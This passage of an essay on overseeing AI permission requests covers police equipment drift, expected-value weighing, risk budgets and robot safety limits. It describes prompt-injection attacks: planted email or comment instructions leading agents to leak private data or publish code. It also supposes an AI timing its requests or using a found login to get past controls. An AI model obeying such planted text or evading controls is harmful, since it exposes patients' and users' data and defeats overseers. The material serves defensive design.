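The test covered only the route for federal agencies, which skips the state coordinators, so it doesn't prove that a fake town police force would have succeeded. Federal agencies were about 4% of the participants but received a third of the controlled items from 2013 to 2015. Of 13 large federal recipients that answered a GAO survey, five either didn't track what their field offices obtained or didn't know whether they tracked it.

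The test led to changes. By November 2017, each federal agency had to sign an agreement and name a coordinator, appointed in writing by a senior executive. Warehouse staff had new training on checking identification and counting items. GAO reports that the Defense Logistics Agency's own inspector general probed the new procedures seven times between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged them effective. Those probes are better evidence than a revised manual would have been, although an outside body might have probed harder.

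### Did the equipment do good or harm?

The programme's drift from its original purpose doesn't settle whether it did harm. In October 2015, police in San Marcos and Hays County, Texas, used mine-resistant trucks to rescue more than 600 people from floodwater. This was far from the purpose of the 1989 law and plainly worthwhile. Other departments told GAO that they used the same kind of truck for drug raids, sometimes several in one day. Drug raids are exactly what Congress first had in mind, and also the sort of use that critics of militarised policing object to most.

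Two studies from 2017 found benefits overall. Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier*, used records of more than 176,000 transfers to about 8,000 local agencies. Counties with more crime may ask for more equipment, which makes a simple comparison misleading. The Pentagon has more surplus to give away after years of high military spending, so they compared counties that often received equipment with counties that seldom did, both after years of high spending and after years of low spending. They estimated that 10% more equipment reduced crime by 5.9 offences per 100,000 people, or 0.24% of the average. The effect is small, but they estimated that an extra $5,800 worth of equipment per county each year brought a social benefit of about $112,000. They found no effect on the number of suspects killed.

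Matthew Harris and three other economists reported in *Peacekeeping Force* that tactical equipment led to fewer citizen complaints, fewer assaults on officers and more drug arrests. Attorney General Jeff Sessions pointed to such findings in 2017 when he announced the end of the Obama limits.

The economists' data showed what police departments held in 2014, but not what they had already returned, destroyed or passed on, as Kenneth Lowande and Ayse Eldes explained in an article for Good Authority (2020). The economists had in effect reconstructed past holdings from what remained, although about one in five weapons and vehicles leaves a department within five years. Anna Gunderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with more detailed audit data, and in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment to local police* (2021) they reported no evidence that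 the equipment reduces crime.

For *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, Lowande examined 3.8 million inventory records and used the recall that followed the 2015 order as a natural experiment. He compared departments that had to return equipment with similar ones that didn't, and found essentially no difference in violent crime or officer safety, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). This is probably the cleanest test so far, but it is narrow. The recall covered 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets, and bayonets probably have little effect on crimes such as burglary. The result is therefore weak evidence about rifles or mine-resistant trucks, which police kept.

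Research on killings by the police is just as divided. *Militarization and Police Violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues, 2017) found that larger transfers were associated with more deaths in police shootings. *Police Safety, Killings by the Police and the Militarization of US Law Enforcement* (Masera, 2019) estimated that militarisation causes 64 additional killings by the police and 12,400 assaults on officers a year. But *Is There a 1033 Effect* (Ajilore, 2017) linked military vehicles to fewer incidents in which police used force. Lowande's criticism of the data applies equally to studies that found harm and studies that found benefits.

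The re-analyses have not ended the debate about crime. In *Violent Crime and the Overmilitarization of US Policing*, Masera (2021) used new data on individual police departments and found a reduction in violent crime 20 times larger than earlier estimates. A quarter of that reduction was crime that had moved to neighbouring areas. A department that counts only its own crime will therefore overestimate how much its equipment reduces crime, much as the hospital AI would overrate a change that made deliveries punctual by delaying the X-rays.

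The studies disagree even about assaults on officers. Harris and his co-authors found a decrease, Bove and Gavrilova found no effect, and Masera found an increase. After more than 30 years and $8.4 billion of equipment, nobody can say with much confidence whether the programme makes people safer. In LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020), Tom Clark, a co-author of the *Counterevidence* paper, says that a government that wants to try out a policy should also pay for the reporting that would show whether it works. Much of the evidence on this programme is permanently lost because the federal government didn't keep its inventories from before 2014.

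### Robots in Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, at the end of a protest march, then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

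The robot was meant to keep people away from explosions, and the police reversed that purpose in one evening. They already had the machine, the explosive and staff who could handle both. The police chief said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone. Many people who dislike the precedent would still defend the decision. Another improvised use that year ended better, when the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to take a rifle away from a barricaded attempted murder suspect, according to GAO.

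San Francisco faced the same question in advance. A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), required the city's police to get a public vote on a written policy for their military equipment, a category that includes remote-controlled ground robots. The police used theirs mainly to inspect suspected bombs and look into dangerous places. One member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, proposed a sentence forbidding the police to use robots as force against any person. The police struck it out and added an option to kill with robots when lives were at imminent risk and nothing else would work. The department said it would use the option only in extreme circumstances, to save innocent lives.

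On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by eight votes to three. Protests and national news coverage followed. A week later the board reversed itself, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

The law partly succeeded, since the city argued about killing by robot before it happened. But the board approved the power on its first vote, with a benevolent justification attached. A week of unusual public attention changed the result, and few equipment policies will ever get that much. Requiring a police department to list the permitted uses of its equipment also gives it a reason to list every use it might conceivably want, which can turn a rare improvisation into a standing power.

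### How a purpose drifts

Six features of the 1033 programme made drift likely:

1. **A broad purpose.** Nearly everything a police department does is a law enforcement activity, so hardly any new use would break the terms.
2. **No real check of need.** Officials read the justification and apply limits based on size, such as one mine-resistant truck per agency and one Humvee for every three officers. GAO was told that most refusals happen because another agency has already been awarded the item.
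3. **Low cost to the recipient.** Departments pay for shipping and upkeep. A price would have made them think about how badly they needed the equipment.
4. **A duty to use it.** Bove and Gavrilova note that agencies must put equipment to use within one year of receiving it. A department that wanted an armoured truck in case of a siege, and has had no siege, now has a reason to send it to something else.
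5. **New users.** In 2016, three quarters of the participating agencies had 50 or fewer full-time officers. University police had joined too, and told GAO that they were worried about shootings on campus.
6. **No date of return.** Controlled items go back when the department no longer needs them, and the department decides when that is.

An invented example shows how the cost and the missing return date combine. A small town expects to need an armoured truck one day a year and values that day at $4,000. If the truck cost $20,000 a year, the town would do without and call a neighbour. If the town pays only $3,000 a year for upkeep, it takes the truck, which is then available for other jobs the rest of the year. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody adds a new use, the chance of at least one new use over ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

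Delehanty and colleagues suggest that having equipment also changes how people think. They cite the "law of the instrument", the idea that someone who has a certain tool will use it on problems that other tools might suit better. This plausibly describes a police department that has an armoured truck, but their evidence is a correlation between equipment transfers and deaths, which doesn't show what any officer was thinking.

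Drift doesn't need all six features. In Dallas, possession and an emergency were enough.

A grant to an AI can easily have the same features. Suppose the director had copied the hospital AI's own words and written that it may use extra computing "to shorten delays that harm patients". Almost any later use would fit. A benevolent justification is a poor statement of purpose, as well as poor evidence. A more specific purpose, such as "to assign beds between seven and ten in the morning", would let a later reader tell whether somebody has gone beyond it. Extra computing also tends to be free to whoever uses it, since the hospital pays the bill centrally. A manager who fears losing an unused allowance in the next budget has much the same incentive to find uses for it as a police department with a year to use its truck.

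### Which controls work

AB 481 addresses most of these features. Before a California police department acquires military equipment, its governing body must approve a policy that states the equipment's purpose and authorised uses. The governing body must also find that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians, which is close to the test of least privilege. Any new purpose, manner of use or user requires fresh approval. Each year the department must report how it used the equipment, what that cost and what complaints it received, and the governing body then votes on whether to renew the policy.

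In theory this is the best of the controls, but there is still little evidence that it changes what police do, and that evidence is mostly single episodes like San Francisco's. The annual report also comes from the department that wants to keep the equipment. If a council never asks how many times the truck went out, or treats the report as a formality, renewal will be close to automatic.

Recalls have a clearer record. After the 2015 order, the Pentagon got back all three types of barred equipment by April 2016. In 2021 Congress banned the transfer of bayonets, among other things, and the agency recalled the last 63 from five departments. After the 2022 order, police returned 240 silencers. Lowande's results suggest that recalling the 2015 items did no detectable damage, which should reassure an overseer who is afraid to withdraw something.

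These recalls were possible because the Pentagon still owned the equipment. Some police departments in Michigan now own their rifles outright, so a future president who wants those rifles back will have to ask the departments for them. The hospital has a similar choice about its AI. The director can withdraw the extra computing within a minute if it runs on the hospital's own account, but may have to negotiate if the supplier has sold the hospital a fixed package in which the AI controls its own allocation.

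It also matters who imposes a limit. The limits that presidents set in 2015 and 2022 each lasted less than three years. The requirements that Congress wrote into law, including local approval and the ban on bayonets, stayed in force through every change of president. A rule that a hospital's next director can cancel by email is weaker than one that the director needs the board's approval to cancel, but it is also easier to correct if it is wrong.

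Inspections have mostly checked whether police still have the equipment. Federal reviewers visit each participating state every two years and compare serial numbers with the inventory. This can show that a truck is still in the garage, but not that the police have used it for floods rather than evictions. GAO's list of uses came from the agencies, and GAO did not check its accuracy. The office that approves requests for controlled equipment has the job of disposing of surplus. Davenport, Welburn and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Excess Property Program*, suggested moving approval to another body, most likely the Justice Department, which is better placed to judge the effects on policing.

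The original purpose is easier to check with an AI system, because the order system can record every draft with its time, author and task. Someone still has to read those records, but the director could do so in an afternoon and find out what the grant had really been for. No one can now do that for police equipment from before 2014.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Congress, presidents and police chiefs changed the purpose of the equipment supplied under the 1033 programme. The programme's history is therefore evidence about the institutions that hold the grants, and it is no evidence that AI systems will stretch theirs. Those institutions will be much the same when the equipment is an AI.

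This could happen at the invented hospital, where the AI has permission to draft corrections to late medication orders. A year later, the finance office notices how well this works and asks the AI to draft switches to cheaper medicines as well. The drafts use the same permission, and a pharmacist still confirms each one. The AI hasn't requested anything, hidden anything or misread an instruction. The tests it passed remain valid, and none would have detected the change, because the AI is doing what the hospital's staff tell it to. But the hospital now also uses the AI to cut its drug bill, when the director approved it for getting medicines to patients on time.

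Unlike a truck, the AI can also add uses of its own. It might begin to draft changes to doses because it has noticed that some look too high. The remedy depends on who started the new use, since retraining the AI won't help if the finance office started it, and a memo to the finance office won't help if the AI did. The log should therefore record who first asked for each kind of task.

Speed is another difference. Congress took seven years to get from Section 1208 to Section 1033, with hearings and votes on the way, while the finance office could redirect the AI in every ward at once in a single morning.

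Withdrawing an AI's permission is technically easier than collecting trucks from several hundred towns, but it may be harder in practice. Bove and Gavrilova found signs that police departments with more equipment let some employees go. If the hospital moves its pharmacists to other work because the AI drafts the corrections, after a year or two it will depend on the permission. A lease helps only if the hospital can manage without the AI when the lease ends.

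Some new uses will be good. The dose that looked too high may really have been too high, and a rule against every unplanned use would have left 600 Texans in the water. In an emergency, the director may have to allow a new use on the spot. Otherwise, the director should treat a new use as a new capability request, whoever thought of it, and apply the same checks of need and scope as for the original request.

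## Weighing the benefit against the possible harm

Checks of need, scope and conduct lower the chance that a grant ends badly, but never to zero. The director of the invented hospital still has to decide how much risk the shorter delays are worth. Let B be the benefit if all goes well, H the harm if it doesn't, and p the chance of serious harm. On the standard rule, the grant is worth making if

(1 − p)B > pH

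The left side is the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it, and the right side is the harm multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Subtracting the right side from the left gives the expected value of granting the request. Refusing has a value of zero because it leaves things as they are.

### Full access or drafting

Suppose, using invented figures, that one unit is the value of sparing one patient a harmful delay, and that the director estimates B and H for one month at a time. Full write access to medication orders has a B of 100 and an H of 20,000, since an AI that can change any dose on any ward could kill patients before anyone noticed. The narrowed grant, under which the AI drafts changes for a pharmacist to confirm, has a B of 60 and an H of 500. Drafting was nearly as fast as full access in the trial, but its B is lower because it also accounts for the pharmacists' time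 and for drafts that wait overnight.

At p = 1%, the director's estimate before any checks, the results are:

full access: 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −101

drafting: 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 500 ≈ +54

If the pharmacy's records support the request, p falls to about 0.13% (0.126% before rounding), as calculated earlier, and full access takes the lead.

| What the director knows | p | Full access | Drafting |
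|---|---|---|---|
| The records support the request | 0.126% | 75 | 59 |
| (Point at which the grants are equal) | 0.205% | 59 | 59 |
| The records support it, but the AI may have timed its request | 0.75% | −51 | 56 |
| Nothing beyond the request | 1% | −101 | 54 |
| The records point to another cause | 4.3% | −774 | 36 |

The last row is too favorable to both grants. If most late deliveries are waiting for lifts, better orders won't speed them up, so B falls as well.

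Drafting is better than refusal until p reaches almost 11%, so the director can be badly wrong about p and still be right to allow it. The choice between drafting and full access depends on whether p is above or below about 0.2%, or one in 500, and hardly any overseer can estimate a probability that finely. By the 3/n rule, the director would need about 1,500 comparable grants without serious harm to show that p is below 0.2%. H is no easier to estimate, and changing it moves the threshold. If full access risked 5,000 units of harm instead of 20,000, the two grants would be equally good at a p of almost 0.9%.

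Still, wrongly choosing full access is much worse than wrongly choosing drafting. Full access leaves the hospital 155 units worse off than drafting would if p is really 1%, while drafting gives up only 15 units if p is really 0.126%. A director deciding between those two values of p should be at least 91% sure of the lower one before choosing full access.

Least privilege would favour drafting even at 0.126%, because drafting meets the two-hour target and the rule doesn't count benefits beyond the task. The expected-value rule does count them, which would be a real argument against least privilege if the overseer knew p exactly. But the extra 15 units are a poor reason to risk 20,000 when the overseer is guessing.

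### Deciding without a precise probability

An overseer who doesn't trust any estimate of p could ignore it and compare only the worst outcomes. At worst, full access would lose 20,000 units, drafting would lose 500 and refusal, on this reckoning, would lose nothing. The director would therefore refuse, even if the chance of harm were one in a billion.

Agencies that guard secrets have rejected the goal of zero risk. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the rules on classified information in 2004. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes its argument that a country should decide how many secret documents it can tolerate losing each year. The number has to be more than zero, or "all operations stop". The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the US intelligence director's office later told agencies,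 in guidance on what to classify, that "eliminating risk entirely" was not an acceptable basis for their rules.

A cap on the possible loss is a more useful form of worst-case thinking. Suppose the hospital's board will not accept any grant that could lead to a loss of more than 1,000 units. That rules out full access at any value of p, and the director can then choose the remaining option with the highest expected value. The director still has to estimate H, but this is much easier than estimating p, because H depends mainly on what the grant allows, which the director can work out from the order system, while p depends on how the AI will behave. A drawback is that the cap would also rule out full access for an AI that was in fact almost perfectly safe.

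Many security officials would also accept a smaller benefit if the hospital could undo the mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide to deploying AI agents, with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the guide's advice to begin with low-risk tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains".

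The premium can count reversibility twice. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores each action by the loss that would remain after compensation, recovery and revocation. A cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract may be for the same sum, but the draft leaves almost no loss. If the director has worked out H this way, it already includes reversibility. A further premium then makes sense only because the overseer also learns from mistakes. A wrong time in a draft takes up a minute of a pharmacist's time and helps the director estimate p, whereas a wrong dose given to a patient provides the same information too late to prevent the harm.

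What the hospital can reverse also matters. The director can withdraw write access in a minute, but can't take back a dose already given or retrieve patient data that has left the building. The director can also refuse a request today and approve it next month, but a patient may get permanently worse in the meantime.

The director could also gather more information before choosing, and the expected-value rule can be used to calculate how much that is worth. Without looking at the pharmacy's records, the director's best choice is drafting, worth 54 units. There is a 79% chance that the records will support the request, in which case full access is worth 75. If they don't, the director stays with drafting, which is then worth 36. The weighted average is about 67, so the check is worth about 12 units. The hospital loses nearly 2 units for each day without drafting, so the check would justify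 a wait of about six days. But the director doesn't have to wait, because the AI can start drafting while somebody reads the records.

Information has this value only if it could change the decision. If the AI could have timed its request to suit the records, drafting would be the better choice whatever the records showed. Checking them would then not help choose between the two grants, though it might still show that the delays have a different cause.

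### What refusal costs

Refusal can cause harm, and giving it a value of zero hides this. If the AI's account of the delays is accurate, patients will keep receiving their medicines late, and some may die. Refusing the drafting permission for nine months would forgo 540 units of benefit, which is more than the 500 units of harm in the worst outcome of granting it.

Overseers are likely to underrate the harm from refusing a request because they seldom get blamed for it. If the AI changes a dose and a patient dies, there will be an inquiry, and the director will have signed the permission. But when a patient dies after an antibiotic arrives three hours late, the death may look like bad luck, and nobody will connect it with a request the director had refused. Directors who want to avoid blame will therefore refuse more often than they should, given the figures.

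Strict rules can even make an organisation less secure, because people find ways around them. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON found that troops often bypassed the classification system out of frustration, and that staff classified documents too low to make them easier to carry between meetings.

The best evidence comes from hospitals. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of access logs from eight Norwegian hospitals, where clinicians could override a refusal if they judged that they needed a patient's record. Overrides made up 17% of all record accesses. Almost three quarters of the staff had permission to override, and in a single month they used it on 54% of the active records that anyone opened. The rule was strict on paper, but in practice it gave most staff wide access, with so many overrides that it was impractical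 to look for the improper ones. If the invented hospital refuses to let the AI even draft, a tired pharmacist might give it a login. The AI would then have full write access, with no lease and no separate record of what it did.

Because caution has drawbacks too, JASON wanted agencies to widen access until risk had "increased to its tolerable maximum", and no further. This approach suits intelligence work, where an extra reader may notice something that the others missed, but it suits AI systems less well because a permission that no task requires adds risk without any benefit. An overseer should accept more risk only for a benefit that somebody has checked.

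For that check, the director should count only the delays that the pharmacist's sample attributes to faulty orders. The director should also compare the grant with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including removing low-value steps. Suppose a redesigned order form would prevent half of the delays that drafting prevents. B for drafting then falls from 60 to 30, and the expected value at p = 1% falls from 54 to about 25. Drafting is still worth allowing, but the hospital should change the form first.

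### Requests that are safe only one at a time

Permissions can interact, so grants that each score well alone can have a negative total. Suppose the AI already drafts changes to orders, and later asks for permission to confirm drafts that pharmacists have written. Judged alone, the new permission has a B of 10 and an H of 300, so at p = 1% it scores about +7. Drafting scored +54. Together, the two permissions let the AI confirm its own drafts, which amounts to full write access and scores −101. The director should therefore calculate the value of everything the AI would hold after the new grant, and subtract the value of what it holds now.

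The most familiar dangerous combination involves planted instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, if it has no access to private data, or if a person approves each message before it goes out. When a task requires an agent to read untrusted content, access private data and send messages, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise it.

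An overseer who takes requests one by one can easily miss this combination. The hospital AI might already read medication orders when it asks in January to read comments that patients' relatives submit online. In March it might ask to email suppliers about shortages. Each request looks routine, but once both are granted, an instruction in a relative's comment could make the AI send out a list of who takes which medicine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that as agents get more tools and data sources, they become open to attack in ways that go well beyond a single prompt.

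The drafting permission satisfies Meta's rule because a pharmacist approves each change, but full write access would break it. Strictly speaking, the hospital AI already has all three properties, since it reads free text, sees medication orders and moves patients between beds. The director could address this by having a separate program read the free text and pass on only fixed fields, such as a ward number or a time. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that an agent that satisfies it can still do harm if the user approves a warning without reading it.

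Small grants can also add up to a large risk without interacting. Mohammadi simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure, meaning money it might not get back. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every purchase passed its own check, but total exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. An attacker could also get $1.5 million past the separate checks by splitting it into small orders.

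Stopping the agents once losses appeared was too late. Exposure ended slightly above the limit even with instant information, and reached 2.2 times the limit with a delay. A shared account that charged each purchase before it went through, and refused any that would overdraw it, kept average exposure at about half the limit regardless of the number of agents.

The simulation assumes that many agents will try to do the same thing at the same moment. Mohammadi found some support for this in public test records, where a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action. A hospital group that runs the same AI on forty wards should expect the copies to make the same request on the same day, and to make the same mistakes.

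### Putting a budget on risk

A shared account of this kind is a risk budget. It limits the total an agent can do or hold in a period, so the overseer doesn't need to know p for each request. The idea comes from the JASON report of 2004, which proposed a currency of risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. A paper copy would take more tokens, because it is easier to lose or pass on. Employees might receive new tokens each year, and anyone who ran out would have to ask a manager.

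Salim and colleagues developed the idea for hospitals as budget-aware role-based access control, which prices a task by the worst damage it could do. If the fine for a privacy breach is 2 units per patient, a search that returns up to 10 records costs 20 units, and one that returns up to 100 costs 200. Staff can also exceed their normal permissions at a higher price. In one example, an intern has 200 units a week and pays 35 for a task that would cost a colleague with the right role 7. The intern can therefore open a record in an emergency, about five times a week at most, but can't copy the whole database. If the hospital suspects someone, it can cut their budget or raise their prices.

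The budget limits the damage that even a malicious employee can do. It was also meant to make honest employees choose safer options, but that depended on them wanting to save units because anyone who ran out early was more likely to be audited. Salim and colleagues didn't know whether staff would behave this way. Staff might avoid looking at records they needed, or use up their remaining units at the end of the week so as not to lose them.

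Any risk budget also depends on its prices. When Mohammadi set prices at half their correct level, exposure passed the limit in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the account. At four times the correct level, the agents completed only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. The second error is disruptive, but people notice it quickly and can correct it, so initial prices should err on the high side. It is also unclear how large the budget should be. According to *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control*, researchers have mostly studied how to add budgets to access control, and much less how to size them.

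### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adapted these schemes to AI agents. An agent starts with little access, gets more for short periods, and pays for the extra access for as long as it holds it. A separate program, the issuer, sets the price and grants or withdraws access, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The scheme has five main parts. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

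| Part | What it means | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has, at no cost | Reading medication orders |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy | Drafting changes to orders |
| Ceiling | Operations and combinations that no budget can buy | Confirming an order |
| Lease | The longest it can hold an extra permission | 20 minutes for drafting |
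| Budget | Units that it spends on extra permissions and that build up again over time | 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

The price of everything the agent holds above its baseline is

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term in the brackets for each extra permission.

The power of a permission, w, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing other people's access.

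The multiplier s on the basic price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ). The ceiling includes Meta's rule, so s is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three properties and 3 for an agent with two, and the issuer always refuses the third. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that brought it, because the agent may remember what it read.

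The last factor, h, raises the price of repeated requests. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds 0.25 × 2^(−m/30), where m is the number of minutes since that request. A request made a moment ago adds 0.25, and one made half an hour ago adds half as much. Refused requests count too, so the price rises for an agent that keeps asking after a refusal.

The issuer approves an extra permission only if the budget covers at least ten minutes of it. If the budget can't cover a permission within the agent's envelope, the request goes to the owner. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer takes back everything above the baseline. Unless the owner adds units, an agent with a full budget can therefore use at most 900 units in an hour: the 600 it starts with and the 300 it gains during that hour. Since each write permission uses at least 3 units a minute, the agent can't hold more than five of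 them for the whole hour.

The agent sees the charge for each option before it chooses, along with the current charge for permissions it isn't using. In the main example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failed build in a public software project. The agent already has one of the three properties because its baseline lets it read comments from strangers, so the charge for permission to read the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change public code adds a second property, so the charge for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

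The agent first gets only read access and finds the fault in six minutes, for 9 units. It then asks for write access. Because this is its second request in six minutes, h for the new permission is about 1.22, and the total price is about 14 units a minute. The agent makes the repair in another six minutes, for about 84 units, and gives up both permissions. The total for the job is about 93 units. If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and held them for the full 20-minute lease, the total would have been 12 × 20 = 240 units.

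Most of that saving comes from giving the permissions back early. An agent that asked for both at the start but released them after the same 12 minutes would have been charged 144 units. The rate rises with repeated requests, which puts the careful agent at a slight disadvantage. It is charged 14 units a minute for write access because it asked in two steps.

In a second example, the agent is summarising comments on another public project when a planted instruction tells it to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private project a minute, and its budget use climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget is too small for the ninth project, so the owner receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 private projects and looks very odd for an agent meant to be summarising comments. Ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access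 to the eight projects it had obtained. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish, while the budget only limits how much private code it can read, and for how long.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has tested in a working system. Both examples come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the model's behaviour visible, and the careful agent's behaviour is an assumption of the example. Real agents might ignore the prices, or save units by leaving the job unfinished. The paper suggests comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices but don't have to pay them, and agents with an enforced budget. If visible prices alone helped, an overseer could introduce them with little effort. The ceiling and the budget would limit an agent's access even if it ignored the prices.

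The prices also don't measure expected harm. They rank permissions by power and by how close each brings the agent to a forbidden combination, not by what a particular patient could lose, so whoever sets the envelope still has to weigh B against H. Because an agent can leak a file within seconds, the proposal would put access whose misuse is irreversible above the ceiling, or require approval for each use.

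Some parts of the scheme would be awkward for a hospital. If the pharmacy's system fails and the AI has to keep asking for urgent permission to write drafts, each request uses more of its budget than the last, just when patients most need the drafts. An attacker could also make the AI waste its budget, leaving none for real work. The proposal sends requests that exceed the remaining budget to the owner instead of refusing them, which helps only if someone answers in time.

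Its guarantees also depend on the issuer controlling every way the agent can act. If the hospital AI finds a pharmacist's login in a shared file, it can change medication orders without spending any units.

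## Requests for physical power

Request (c) in the invented hospital case is for higher speed and lifting limits for the delivery robots. Nobody can check a robot's turn before the robot makes it, as a pharmacist can check a drafted medication order before it reaches a patient. The director of operations therefore has to work out what the robots could do to a person at those limits if the AI kept making the same mistakes it makes now.

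### Seven kinds of physical power

| Kind | What more of it changes | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Impacts are harder, and people have less time to step aside | A robot rounds a corner before a patient with a walking frame can move |
| Force | The machine can push or squeeze harder after contact | A robot keeps pushing against an occupied wheelchair |
| Payload | Heavier things can fall, and the machine takes longer to stop | A stack of linen slides off onto a child |
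| Reach | More people and objects are within range | An arm extends over a bed rail |
| Tools | The type of injury changes | A robot that carried towels now carries boiling water |
| Number of machines | People meet them more often, and one fault appears everywhere at once | Twenty robots stop in front of fire doors |
| Freedom of movement | Different people can be in the way | A robot from the basement enters the children's ward |

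Giving an AI more robots, or faster ones, can increase the harm from its mistakes even if its software stays the same. Suppose the AI mistakes a glass door for an open passage once in every 10,000 trips. If it runs 20 robots that each make ten trips a day, one of them will hit a door about every 50 days. With 100 robots, this will happen about every ten days. A faster robot might also break the glass instead of just bumping it.

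A robot's tool can matter more than its strength. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that in 2016 Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a "wimpy" robot is acceptable beside people if it handles a knife. Capping the robot's force does little in that case, because a knife needs little force to injure someone. The Dallas police likewise didn't need a stronger robot to kill a man, because they had the robot carry an explosive.

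Approving one request can also give an AI system several kinds of physical power. A robot allowed to lift 40 kg instead of 20 needs motors that can push harder, even if the request was only about weight.

### Three times the speed

Suppose the hospital's robots weigh 60 kg each. They may now travel at 0.5 metres a second, a slow walk, and carry 20 kg. The AI asks for 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk, and 40 kg. The energy of a moving body is

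kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

For an empty robot, this gives:

at 0.5 m/s: ½ × 60 × 0.5² = 7.5 joules

at 1.5 m/s: ½ × 60 × 1.5² = 67.5 joules

Three times the speed means nine times the energy, because the formula squares the speed.

The robot also needs more room to stop. If it takes t seconds to react and then brakes with a constant force F, its stopping distance at speed v and total mass m is

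d = vt + mv² ÷ 2F

The first term is the distance the robot covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The table uses invented values of 0.2 seconds for t and 90 newtons for F. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) The last column adds the distance a person walks towards the robot, at 1.6 m/s, before it stops.

| Speed and load | Energy | Stopping distance | Clear space needed |
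|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s, empty | 7.5 J | 0.18 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s, 20 kg (present limits) | 10 J | 0.21 m | 1.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s, empty | 67.5 J | 1.05 m | 3.0 m |
| 1.5 m/s, 40 kg (full request) | 112.5 J | 1.55 m | 4.5 m |

At the higher speed, a 40 kg load adds half a metre to the stopping distance if the brakes limit how quickly the robot can stop. If the wheels skid first, the load makes little difference, because a heavier robot also grips the floor harder, but a wet floor makes the stopping distance much longer. In either case, a hard stop can throw the load off.

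The need for clear space may defeat the purpose of the request. If a ward corridor has a door every three metres, and somebody could step out of any of them, a fully loaded robot can hardly ever count on 4.5 clear metres. It would have to slow down at nearly every door and lose much of the time the AI hoped to save.

### What the safety standards allow

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with its tools and workplace. Part 1 now has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Their safety controls usually have to meet only a lower reliability rating, according to IBF Solutions, but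 the vast majority of robots fall into the other class. A stronger motor could therefore move a machine into the class with stricter rules. Part 1 also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, according to the US standards body ANSI. Part 2 now explicitly covers the tool, the parts a robot handles and the intended use, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

These rules are for workplaces. ISO (2025) limits Part 2's scope where "the public or non-working adults have access", as they do in a ward corridor. The director can use the standard's methods, but compliance doesn't prove that patients are safe.

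The revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. It offers four methods: the robot can stop when someone comes close, move only when a person guides it by hand, keep a safe distance by adjusting its speed, or limit its power and force so that a collision injures no one. For the last method, it sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, traces the figures to the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

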